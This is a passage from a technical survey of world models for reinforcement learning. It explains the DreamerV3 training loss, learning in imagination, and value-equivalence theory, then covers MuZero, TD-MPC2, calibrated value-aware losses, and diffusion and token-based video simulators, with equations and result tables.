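KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Here it measures how much the image added to the model's prediction. The gap between the two sides shrinks as $q$ gets closer to the true posterior, so raising the bound pushes the encoder towards that posterior.

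Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, modified this bound for DreamerV3, the third version of the agent:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_q\sum_t\big[\,1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\,\big],$$

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}&=-\ln p(o_t\mid z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t)\\
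\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}&=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\operatorname{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}&=\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\operatorname{sg}(p)]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ stops the gradient, so training treats whatever is inside it as fixed.

- **Observation.** Reconstruction forces the latent state to contain what the camera saw. The main objection to this term, as Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, put it while proposing a version without a decoder, is that it can fill the latent state with pixel detail irrelevant to behaviour.
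- **Reward and continuation.** The flag $c_t$ is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The agent needs both predictions to learn from imagined experience.
- **Dynamics.** $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior towards it. This is what teaches the model to predict.
- **Representation.** $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ does the reverse, and makes the encoder favour states that are easy to predict.

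With a weight of 1 on both divergences and no clipping, their gradients would add up to the gradient of the divergence in the original bound. The weight of 0.1 means that training mostly moves the prior toward the encoder's output, rather than simplifying that output to match the prior. Collapse is still a risk, because both divergences would be zero if the encoder ignored the image altogether. Reconstruction discourages this, as does clipping the divergences at 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), a technique called *free bits*. Below that level the divergence terms have no gradient, so each image can add a little information without penalty.

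These details matter for the claim that one configuration works everywhere. Earlier versions needed a different weight on the representation term for each kind of environment, high for cluttered 3D scenes and low for simple games in which a single pixel can matter. When Hafner and colleagues removed techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, performance fell most without the split divergence and free bits.

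Rewards and sensor readings also differ in scale from task to task, and Dreamer compresses large values with

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),$$

which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps their sign.

### Learning to act in imagination

Dreamer replaces PlaNet's search with a policy network, the *actor*, and a value network, the *critic*. The steps below repeat throughout training:

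1. **Act.** The agent updates its latent state with the latest observation, samples an action from the actor, and stores the outcome. It does no lookahead.
2. **Fit the model.** It draws a batch of stored sequences and takes a gradient step on the loss above.
3. **Imagine.** Each latent state in those sequences can serve as a starting point. The actor picks an action, the recurrent network updates the memory, the prior supplies $u$, and the output heads predict reward and continuation. Rollouts have a horizon of 16 steps, and the model never draws an image.
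4. **Estimate returns.** The agent works backwards from the last imagined state, where the estimate is the critic's value:

$$R_t^\lambda=r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big],\qquad R_T^\lambda=v_T.$$

5. **Update the critic** so that it predicts these returns. It outputs a distribution over returns, because the same state can lead to very different outcomes.
6. **Update the actor** by making actions that beat the critic's expectation more likely:

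$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}}=-\sum_t\Big[\operatorname{sg}\Big(\frac{R_t^\lambda-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\Big)\ln\pi(a_t\mid z_t)+\eta\,H[\pi(\cdot\mid z_t)]\Big].$$

The formula for returns in the Nature paper has $v_t$, but $v_{t+1}$ matches the definition in the first Dreamer paper. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the imagined rollout. At $\lambda=0$ it uses one imagined reward and then the critic's value, while at $\lambda=1$ it uses every imagined reward and the critic's value only at the end. With $\gamma=0.997$, rewards hundreds of steps away still count, so the critic has to estimate most of the long-term return.

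In the actor's loss, $S$ is the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time. $H$ is the entropy of the policy, and including it rewards trying different actions. Dividing by $S$ lets Dreamer use the same exploration weight, $\eta=3\times10^{-4}$, in every domain. The lower limit of 1 keeps the division from amplifying noise when rewards are rare.

In practice, the belief state lets the actor be a simple feedforward network with no memory of its own, because the latent state already summarises the past.

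*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach with a different actor update. The first Dreamer differentiated the predicted value back through the learned dynamics to the actions, whereas DreamerV3 uses the update above, which requires no gradient through the dynamics. The 2019 experiments also showed that the agent needs the critic to account for anything past the imagination horizon. Without it, results depended heavily on the horizon's length. On 20 control tasks from images, the first Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps, while PlaNet averaged 332. Both used an RSSM trained by reconstruction, so much of Dreamer's advantage came from how it used the model.

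### What DreamerV3 achieved

For the Nature paper, Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, with the same hyperparameters throughout and one GPU per agent. They compared it with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm that also kept fixed settings, and with specialised agents tuned for each domain. DreamerV3 beat PPO in every domain. Against the specialists it did as follows:

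| Domain | Tasks | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million frames | above MuZero and Rainbow |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million frames | above PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | 100 million frames | above IMPALA and R2D2+, which had 1 billion |
| Robot control from joint readings | 20 | 1 million steps | level with DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
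| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | above DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |

The DMLab row is the most relevant because its tasks test spatial and temporal reasoning from a first-person view. But IMPALA and R2D2+ were not designed to learn from little data, so the tenfold reduction in data somewhat overstates Dreamer's advantage.

The best-known result is collecting diamonds in Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player must first collect or make eleven other items, from a log to an iron pickaxe, in a randomly generated world. The agent saw a 64 by 64 image and its inventory, chose among 25 actions, and received +1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode. An episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. The agent found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Each run took nine days on one GPU and used no human demonstrations. PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow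 got no further than the iron pickaxe.

Hafner and colleagues made the game easier in one respect, by speeding up block breaking. This normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, which an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would essentially never do. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, kept the normal speed, but it learned from human play and needed 720 GPUs for nine days. Although DreamerV3 found a diamond in every run, it did not find one in every episode, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it solves the task only occasionally.

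The Minecraft result is also weaker evidence for memory than it looks, because the environment supplied part of the history that a belief state would otherwise have to retain. The agent's inputs included the largest number of each item it had held since the episode began, so it could see which milestones it had passed. It still had to remember where it had been, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that memory contributed.

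The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two later projects on real robots. DayDreamer trained Dreamer online, and MoDem-V2 applied a related model to manipulation.

### Testing what a single frame hides

More direct evidence comes from experiments on JEPAs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, start from a short proof. If a camera has no motion blur, the image depends only on the configuration $q_t$ of the scene, meaning the positions and angles of its parts. So $o_t=g(q_t)$, and an encoder that sees one frame gives

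$$z_t=e(o_t)=e(g(q_t)).$$

The right-hand side doesn't include the velocity $\dot q_t$, so no encoder of any size can recover it unless the position determines it. The best possible predictor from one such latent state averages over all the velocities the ball might have. Goal images have the same limitation, since a picture of an upright pendulum doesn't show whether the pendulum should stop there or swing through.

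To test this, Zhang and colleagues rendered pairs of states with the same positions and opposite velocities. The first frames are identical, pixel for pixel, and the true futures then diverge. They measured how far apart the model's two predicted futures moved, as a ratio to the true separation:

| What the predictor receives | Coasting ball | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0 | 0 |
| Three frames side by side | 0.89 | 0.21 |
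| Three frames through a recurrent network | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| One frame plus a motion code | 0.66 | 1.15 |

The paper's own remedy is the motion code in the last row, computed by subtracting the latent states of successive frames and passing the differences through a small network. In a task where the agent had to come to rest at a goal, the motion code cut the mean final distance on the pole-and-cart system from 0.49 with the one-frame model to 0.18. The recurrent version reached the goal more often than the motion-code version on two of the three systems and less often on the third.

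The proof and the controlled tests are convincing, but the paper's results on published models are less so. On four released LeWorldModel checkpoints, a linear readout recovered position with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 and velocity no better than chance. But the velocity readout was also no better than chance with three frames, which doesn't follow from the proof. The benchmarks are part of the reason. In the released Push-T environment, objects lose all their speed at every step, so there is hardly any coasting to represent. Zhang and colleagues turned this damping off to test the Push-T checkpoint on opposite velocities. The model failed, but it had never been trained on undamped motion.

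A second experiment tests whether a latent state that contains the hidden velocity can also be used to predict it at later steps. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) trained two recurrent JEPAs on a simulated oscillating system with hidden velocity and frames missing from the input. Each model was given a sequence of actions and had to predict, without further observations, whether the velocity would be positive five steps later.

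One model used an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with a vector as its latent state. The other, UWM-JEPA, used a density matrix, which quantum physics uses to generalise a probability distribution. Its eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to one, as probabilities do. The predictor can only rotate this matrix, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so the amount of uncertainty in the full latent state stays constant over a rollout of any length.

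Averaged over three training runs, UWM-JEPA was right 77% of the time and the LSTM version 53%. The LSTM version always gave the more common answer, which was correct 53% of the time. When UWM-JEPA was given the wrong actions as input, its accuracy fell to 64%, so its predictions depended on the actions.

Both models had memory, so memory alone does not explain the difference in their results. Before any rollout, a linear readout recovered the hidden velocity about equally well from each, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 for UWM-JEPA and 0.89 for the LSTM. The difference arose when they predicted without new observations. Recurrent networks trained directly to answer the question still reached about 95% in that setting, so the failure came from combining an LSTM with this JEPA loss.

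The training method also needed a simulator. With recorded data alone, UWM-JEPA learned to ignore actions, because the target encoder's input already included their effects. Radha and Goktas fixed this by simulating what would have happened under other actions, which isn't possible with ordinary video. Their result supports the claim that a latent state has to preserve uncertainty during a rollout as well as record the past, which is narrower than the claim that recurrence is necessary.

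### Other ways to remember

An agent can get velocity more simply by looking at several frames at once, as the three-frame row above shows. TD-MPC2, one of the main alternatives to Dreamer, does this for image inputs. Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depends on frame stacking and image augmentation, which are in its released code but not mentioned in its paper.

Stacking frames works as long as the relevant past fits in the stack. Three frames are enough to estimate a ball's speed, but once PlaNet's cart has been out of view for three frames, it no longer appears in the stack. A recurrent memory has no such cutoff, but it must compress the whole past into a vector of fixed size, and the agent cannot recover information that the memory has overwritten.

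A transformer can instead access each step stored in its context window directly. This makes recall easier, but computation increases as the window grows, and the model loses anything older than the window. *TransDreamerV3* combines a transformer with DreamerV3 on the suspicion that the RSSM's poor long-term memory explains its uneven results in Minecraft. Exploration is also hard in Minecraft, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The Dreamer series has also moved to a transformer with Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds from recorded play alone (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

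## The case for modelling only what planning needs (MuZero and TD-MPC2)

A clock hangs on the wall opposite the robot vacuum cleaner's dock. Its second hand is perfectly predictable, so a JEPA can keep it in the latent state without raising its prediction error, and a reconstruction-based model has to reproduce it. Neither loss depends on whether the clock matters for cleaning. A control-oriented model learns from rewards and values (and, in MuZero, from good actions). The clock affects none of these, so tracking it does not lower the loss.

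This matters because a network's capacity and training data are limited. With unlimited amounts of both, it could model the clock along with everything else without harm. In practice it will make errors somewhere, and its designer would like them to fall where they don't change a decision.

### From likelihood to value

Suppose the robot turns a corner and ends up on the left half of a rug, on the right half, or at the top of the stairs. The two halves of the rug have a value of 10 and the stairs have a value of −50. Here are the true probabilities and two models of them:

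| | Left half | Right half | Stairs | KL divergence from the truth | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 4 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 4 |
| Model B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 7 |

Models are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which minimises the KL divergence. By that measure, B is much better than A. But B predicts only half the true risk of the stairs, so the value it gives for the turn is too high. The value under A is exactly right, because its errors only mix up two equally good outcomes.

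Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training on the error in the last column instead. The agent doesn't know the true value function when it fits the model, so their loss takes the worst case over a set $\mathcal F$ of candidates:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{s,a}\ \sup_{V\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p}[V(s')]\Big|^2 .$$

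Likelihood does control this error, but only loosely. By Pinsker's inequality,

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{p}[V]-\mathbb E_{\hat p}[V]\Big|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}\ \max|V| ,$$

so a perfect likelihood fit gives perfect values. The converse fails badly. If $V$ is the same in every state, the left side is zero however wrong the model is, an extreme case that Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, uses to make the point.

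That second paper also removes the worst case, which is hard to optimise. Value iteration, a standard planning method, computes a sequence of value functions $V_0, V_1, V_2,\dots$, each from the one before. Computing $V_{k+1}$ correctly only requires a model that gives the correct expectation of $V_k$. So Farahmand's algorithm fits the model to the current value estimate, uses the model for one update, then refits it to the new estimate.

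This approach is circular because the model learns from value estimates that come partly from the model itself. Early value-aware losses did poorly with deep networks. In 2022, *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposed a compromise that keeps the ordinary squared error on the next state but weights it by how steeply the estimated value changes there.

### Value equivalence

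Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a definition. It uses the *Bellman operator*, the basic update of value-based planning. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state,

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

This means taking one step with $\pi$, collecting the reward, and letting $v$ stand for everything afterwards. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to $V^\pi$. A learned model has its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, with predicted rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

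$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V .$$

A planner that applies only those updates to only those functions gets the same answers from the model as from the real environment.

Model A meets this condition for the one value function in the table. So does any model that gives the stairs a probability of 0.1, however it splits the remaining 0.9 between the halves of the rug. If we add a second function, worth 1 on the right half and 0 elsewhere, the model must also get the probability of the right half correct, and only the true distribution meets the condition.

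The same thing happens in general. Each new policy or function adds equations that the model must satisfy, so the set of acceptable models can shrink but never grow. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, Grimm and colleagues show that the acceptable transition models have at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S|\,|A|-mk\big)$$

degrees of freedom. With 100 states, 4 actions and 4 independent policies, each new independent function lowers this bound by 400, and the hundredth leaves only the true model. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no constraint. So if an agent computes values as a weighted sum of 20 fixed features, a model that is value equivalent for those 20 features is as good for that agent as a perfect one.

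Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. They compared the two objectives on small problems (a gridworld with four rooms, a catching game, and balancing a pole on a cart), using each to train models of limited capacity on data from random actions. Value equivalence led to better policies than maximum likelihood throughout, especially when capacity was most limited.

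There is a problem at the other extreme. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, one of them is "1 when the second hand points up", and the model has to track the clock after all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, fix this by considering only functions that are the value function of some policy. A model is *proper value equivalent* if

$$\tilde V^\pi=V^\pi\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi,$$

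where $\tilde V^\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ inside the model. If no policy in $\Pi$ acts on what the clock shows, none of their values depend on it, so the model can move the hands in any way. Even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, several different models usually qualify.

Any model that gives every policy its correct value is good enough for optimal planning, and the proof takes one line. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy inside the model. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

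$$V^{\tilde\pi}=\tilde V^{\tilde\pi}\ \ge\ \tilde V^{\pi}=V^{\pi}.$$

The equalities hold by definition, and the inequality holds because $\tilde\pi$ is optimal in the model. In the four-room gridworld, one such model gave every policy its correct value even though it moved the agent diagonally, which the real environment forbids.

The guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every deterministic policy, and there are far more of these than an agent can check. If the model is inaccurate for one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the planner may never find it.

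### MuZero

The best-known control-oriented model is older than the theory. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero at DeepMind as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that had reached superhuman play in the three board games with the rules built in. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. It uses three networks:

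- **Representation.** An encoder turns the recent history into an initial latent state $z^0$. For Atari games, the history is the last 32 frames and actions.
- **Dynamics.** Given a latent state and an action, a second network predicts the reward and the next latent state, $(\hat r^k, z^{k+1})=f(z^k,a_{t+k})$. The superscript counts imagined steps since the last real observation.
- **Prediction.** A third network reads a policy and a value off each latent state, $(\hat p^k,\hat v^k)=g(z^k)$.

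Before each decision, MuZero runs a tree search through these networks, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\hat p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)} .$$

$Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after this action, $N$ is the number of times they tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second part favours actions that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new node, MuZero calls the dynamics and prediction networks once each, then passes the predicted rewards and the new node's value back up the path. After the last simulation, the agent picks its real action according to how often the search visited each one.

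The search also produces the training targets. The policy target $\pi_t$ is the share of visits that each action received, which is usually a better policy than the network's own first guess. The value target combines $n$ steps of recorded reward with the value $\nu$ that the search found at the end of them:

$$v_t^{\text{targ}}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}.$$

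In board games, the target is simply the final result. To train, MuZero takes a stretch of stored experience, encodes its starting history, and feeds the recorded actions through the dynamics network for $K=5$ steps. It compares every output with what the agent later recorded:

$$\mathcal L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(\hat r^k,r_{t+k})+\ell_v(\hat v^k,v^{\text{targ}}_{t+k})+\ell_p(\hat p^k,\pi_{t+k})\Big]+\beta\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

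The last term is weight decay. Gradients flow back through all five steps to update all three networks. Better networks improve the search, which in turn produces better training targets.

MuZero sets the weights on the observation and latent terms of the general template to zero, so it is never trained to predict the next frame or its encoding. Two screens with the same prospects can therefore share a latent state, and the latent dynamics need not resemble the game's. AlphaZero's search used a simulator to determine which moves were legal and when the game was over. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network, which quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training data. The search can also continue past checkmate, and the networks are trained to keep predicting the same result from there.

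MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also outscored R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games. It is harder to say how much the model contributed to these results. In Go, search worked as well with the learned model as with a perfect simulator, even when searches ran a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well with a single simulation, which is equivalent to using the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues also retrained the system on the game Ms. Pac-Man with a standard model-free loss and no search. This version learned more slowly and ended up much worse, which they attribute to the quality of the training targets that search provides. So in Atari, the model may have contributed more by improving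 the training targets than by enabling search during play.

Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the proper value equivalence error, but only for the policy that collects the data. The planning guarantee requires equivalence for all policies. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that the model's value errors grow as the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data. Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by storing past ones with their value functions and adding a loss term for them. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across the 57 Atari games.

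### TD-MPC2

MuZero's search tries actions one at a time, which doesn't suit a robot whose every joint can take any torque in a range. TD-MPC2, from Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, keeps the idea of predicting rewards and values but replaces the tree with MPC. It has an encoder, a latent dynamics network, a reward network, a value network $\hat Q(z,a)$ that estimates the return after a given action, and a policy network. The first four train together on

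$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^t\Big[\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-\operatorname{sg}(e(o_{t+1}))\rVert^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big],\qquad q_t=r_t+\gamma\bar Q\big(\hat z_{t+1},\pi(\hat z_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, and the factor $\lambda$ gives less weight to later steps. TD-MPC2 treats reward and value prediction as classification over bins on a logarithmic scale, so one configuration can handle tasks with very different rewards. The value target is one recorded reward plus the value predicted from the next state onward by $\bar Q$, a slowly updated copy of the value network. This is *temporal-difference* learning, the "TD" in the name. The policy network trains separately to pick actions with a high $\hat Q$, with a bonus for varied actions.

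MuZero lacks the first term, which is the prediction loss of a JEPA with a stop-gradient on the target. This term makes TD-MPC2 a hybrid of the control-oriented and predictive families. The reward and value terms also help prevent collapse, because a constant latent state can't predict rewards that vary.

At each decision, the planner searches much as PlaNet does with the cross-entropy method, but it starts from its previous plan, shifted by one step, and also tries some action sequences that the policy network proposes. It refits the Gaussian to a score-weighted average of the sequences rather than a plain one. The score of a sequence is its predicted rewards plus the value network's estimate at the end:

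$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\hat r_{t+h}+\gamma^H\hat Q(\hat z_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

The value estimate lets a planner with a short horizon take account of rewards far beyond it.

The original TD-MPC sometimes diverged because its gradients exploded. TD-MPC2 splits the latent vector into groups and applies a softmax to each, so that the entries in each group are positive and sum to one. Hansen and colleagues call this normalization essential to stable training.

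Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks with one set of hyperparameters. It beat the original TD-MPC, DreamerV3 and SAC, a standard model-free method, in all four groups of tasks. The margin was wide on the hardest tasks, such as making a simulated dog run. With camera images as input, TD-MPC2 did about as well as DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues, who developed DreamerV3, got results more favourable to it in their own tests, so the comparison is not settled.

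Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million recorded steps:

| Parameters (millions) | Score out of 100 | GPU days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 | 68.0 | 12 |
| 317 | 70.6 | 33 |

The TD-MPC2 paper concludes that performance has not saturated. This looks optimistic, since the last increase in model size multiplied the parameters by more than six and added 2.6 points, while the one before it multiplied them by 2.5 and added 10.9.

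*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, and lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### When outcomes are random

MuZero and TD-MPC2 both use deterministic dynamics, so the same latent state and action always give the same prediction. A designer who expects random outcomes might prefer a model that samples its predictions, as the RSSM does. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual value-aware losses produce wrong results when used to train such models, even with unlimited data.

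Suppose the bedroom door is open 70% of the time when the robot arrives. An open door has a value of 10 and a closed one a value of 0, so the expected value is 7. Training samples a predicted outcome $\hat s'$ from the model, takes the real outcome $s'$ from the data, and penalises the squared difference in value. On average this comes to

$$\mathbb E\big(V(\hat s')-V(s')\big)^2=\big(\mathbb E[V(\hat s')]-\mathbb E[V(s')]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}V(\hat s')+\operatorname{Var}V(s').$$

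The first term is the error that the loss should measure, and the last depends only on the world. The middle term penalises the model for varied predictions, even when the variation is correct. The true model, with the door open 70% of the time, has an average loss of $0+21+21=42$, while a model in which the door is always open has $9+0+21=30$. Training therefore settles on the second model, which predicts a value of 10.

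The correction is to draw at least two predictions from the model, estimate the variance that the sampling adds, and subtract it. With exactly two, the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\big(V(\hat s'_1)-V(s')\big)\big(V(\hat s'_2)-V(s')\big),$$

whose average is the first and last terms above without the middle one. The true model then has the lowest possible loss, 21.

MuZero's loss also trains the value function on imagined states, which causes a further problem. Even if the model samples outcomes with the correct probabilities, the imagined door and the real one are independent draws. States with an imagined open door and states with an imagined closed door therefore both get a target of 10 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. Their value estimates both move towards 7, and so no longer reflect that an open door is better. Subtracting the variance doesn't fix this. Voelcker and colleagues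 recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function with an ordinary temporal-difference loss.

Deterministic models avoid the bias, even when the environment is random, because a latent state doesn't have to correspond to any real situation. For example, the model can output a "door 70% open" state with a value of 7. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model always gets the one-step expected values right. But a latent-consistency term like TD-MPC2's can interfere with this, because it pushes the prediction towards the average of the possible next latent states. The value of that average equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the latent state (up to a constant).

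On small random problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error in all but the nearly deterministic cases. Voelcker and colleagues then tried it in an agent similar to TD-MPC2, on seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks but not on the humanoid tasks. Because those simulators are deterministic, only the small problems provide evidence that the correction helps in a stochastic environment.

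The same experiments partly support Farahmand's iterative loss, which earlier studies had found unstable. With a modern latent architecture, it was stable and performed as well as MuZero's loss or better.

### When rewards are rare or incomplete

A model that learns from rewards learns little until the robot earns one. Before then, it can fit its targets perfectly by predicting zero reward and zero value everywhere, even from a constant latent state. This is Farahmand's constant value function again, for which every transition model is equally good. The search also has no differences in predicted reward or value to guide it, so its policy targets are not much help.

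EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), addresses this with a self-supervised consistency loss. In its squared-error form, such a loss is

$$\big\lVert f^m\big(e(o_t),a_t,\dots,a_{t+m-1}\big)-\operatorname{sg}\big(e(o_{t+m})\big)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $f^m$ stands for $m$ steps of the dynamics network. The model rolls forward from one observation and compares its prediction with the encoding of the observation that actually followed. This requires no reward, so every frame can train the dynamics from the first episode. EfficientZero went on to exceed the human mean and median on 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. More direct evidence comes from Voelcker and colleagues, whose agent needed the consistency term to get anywhere on the humanoid tasks.

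The term has since become common, with versions in TD-MPC2 and in UniZero, the 2025 hybrid of MuZero and a JEPA-style loss. Its use partly retreats from the original argument. Before rewards arrive, the encoder has no signal for which details matter, and it may still use capacity on the clock. Even with good dynamics, the agent still has to explore to find the reward.

If the reward is incomplete, a control-oriented model can discard information that the agent needs to act safely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in that information. For example, if the designer rewards a cleaning robot for picking up dirt but doesn't penalise it for running over a cat's tail, the model can merge the states with and without a tail on the rug. A safety rule added later can't prevent the accident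 if it relies on that latent state, because the state no longer records whether a tail is there.

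## The case for simulating observations (diffusion and video models)

A model that generates full camera frames has to draw a cat's tail even if no reward depends on it. A designer who later adds a rule about tails can therefore train a new policy in the same model. Much of the case for simulating observations is that designers can train the model before choosing the reward or even the task.

Video is also plentiful, and even unlabeled video shows how doors swing, water spills and glasses fall off tables.

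A generated frame has the same format as a real one, so any policy that takes images can run in the simulator without changes. For this reason, *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) describes its model as a drop-in substitute for the environment. People can also spot mistakes by watching the output, such as a cup passing through a table. Finding the same error in a vector of 192 numbers would take a specially trained readout.

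Google DeepMind has taken the argument furthest, presenting its video simulator in NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* as a way to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

### Making a frame by removing noise

Most of these simulators are diffusion models, which learn to restore images from noise. One training step for a model with actions looks like this:

1. Take a recorded frame $o_{t+1}$, along with the frames and actions that came before it.
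2. Pick a noise level $\sigma$ and add random noise, $x=o_{t+1}+\sigma\epsilon$ with $\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$.
3. Give a network $D$ the noisy frame, the noise level, the past frames and the actions, and train it to output the clean frame.

The denoising loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\lVert D(x;\,\sigma,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{\le t})-o_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

This is the observation term of the general template, with a noisy copy of the answer as an extra input. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps. A step from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ mixes the current image with the network's output:

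$$x\leftarrow\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)D(x;\,\sigma,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{\le t}).$$

When the noise level reaches zero, $x$ is the next frame. It joins the history, the policy picks another action, and the process starts again.

A squared error normally leads a model to predict the average of the possible futures, which was the trouble with the cat in the doorway. Taking several steps avoids this. Suppose a single number describes the outcome, −1 if the cat goes left and +1 if it goes right, with equal odds. The best possible network then outputs $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, the average of the two outcomes weighted by how well each fits the noisy value. Here are three steps from a random starting value of 5:

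| Noise level | Current value | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The last step returns 1.00, so the cat goes right. If the starting value had been −5, the cat would have gone left. A model that stopped after the first call would return 0.05, which corresponds to a faint cat on both sides of the door.

Alonso and colleagues saw the same effect in the Atari game Boxing. With one denoising step, the opponent was blurry because the model couldn't predict its movement, but the agent's own boxer was sharp because the model received the agent's action as an input. With several steps, both boxers were sharp.

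### Making a frame token by token

Another approach borrows from language models. IRIS, a well-known example, works as follows:

1. An autoencoder converts each frame into a short list of tokens, each of which is a code from a fixed vocabulary.
2. A transformer predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, given the earlier tokens and the actions.
3. A decoder turns the finished list back into an image.

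If $k^i_{t+1}$ is the $i$-th token of the next frame, the transformer's loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\ln p\big(k^i_{t+1}\mid k^{<i}_{t+1},\,k_{\le t},\,a_{\le t}\big).$$

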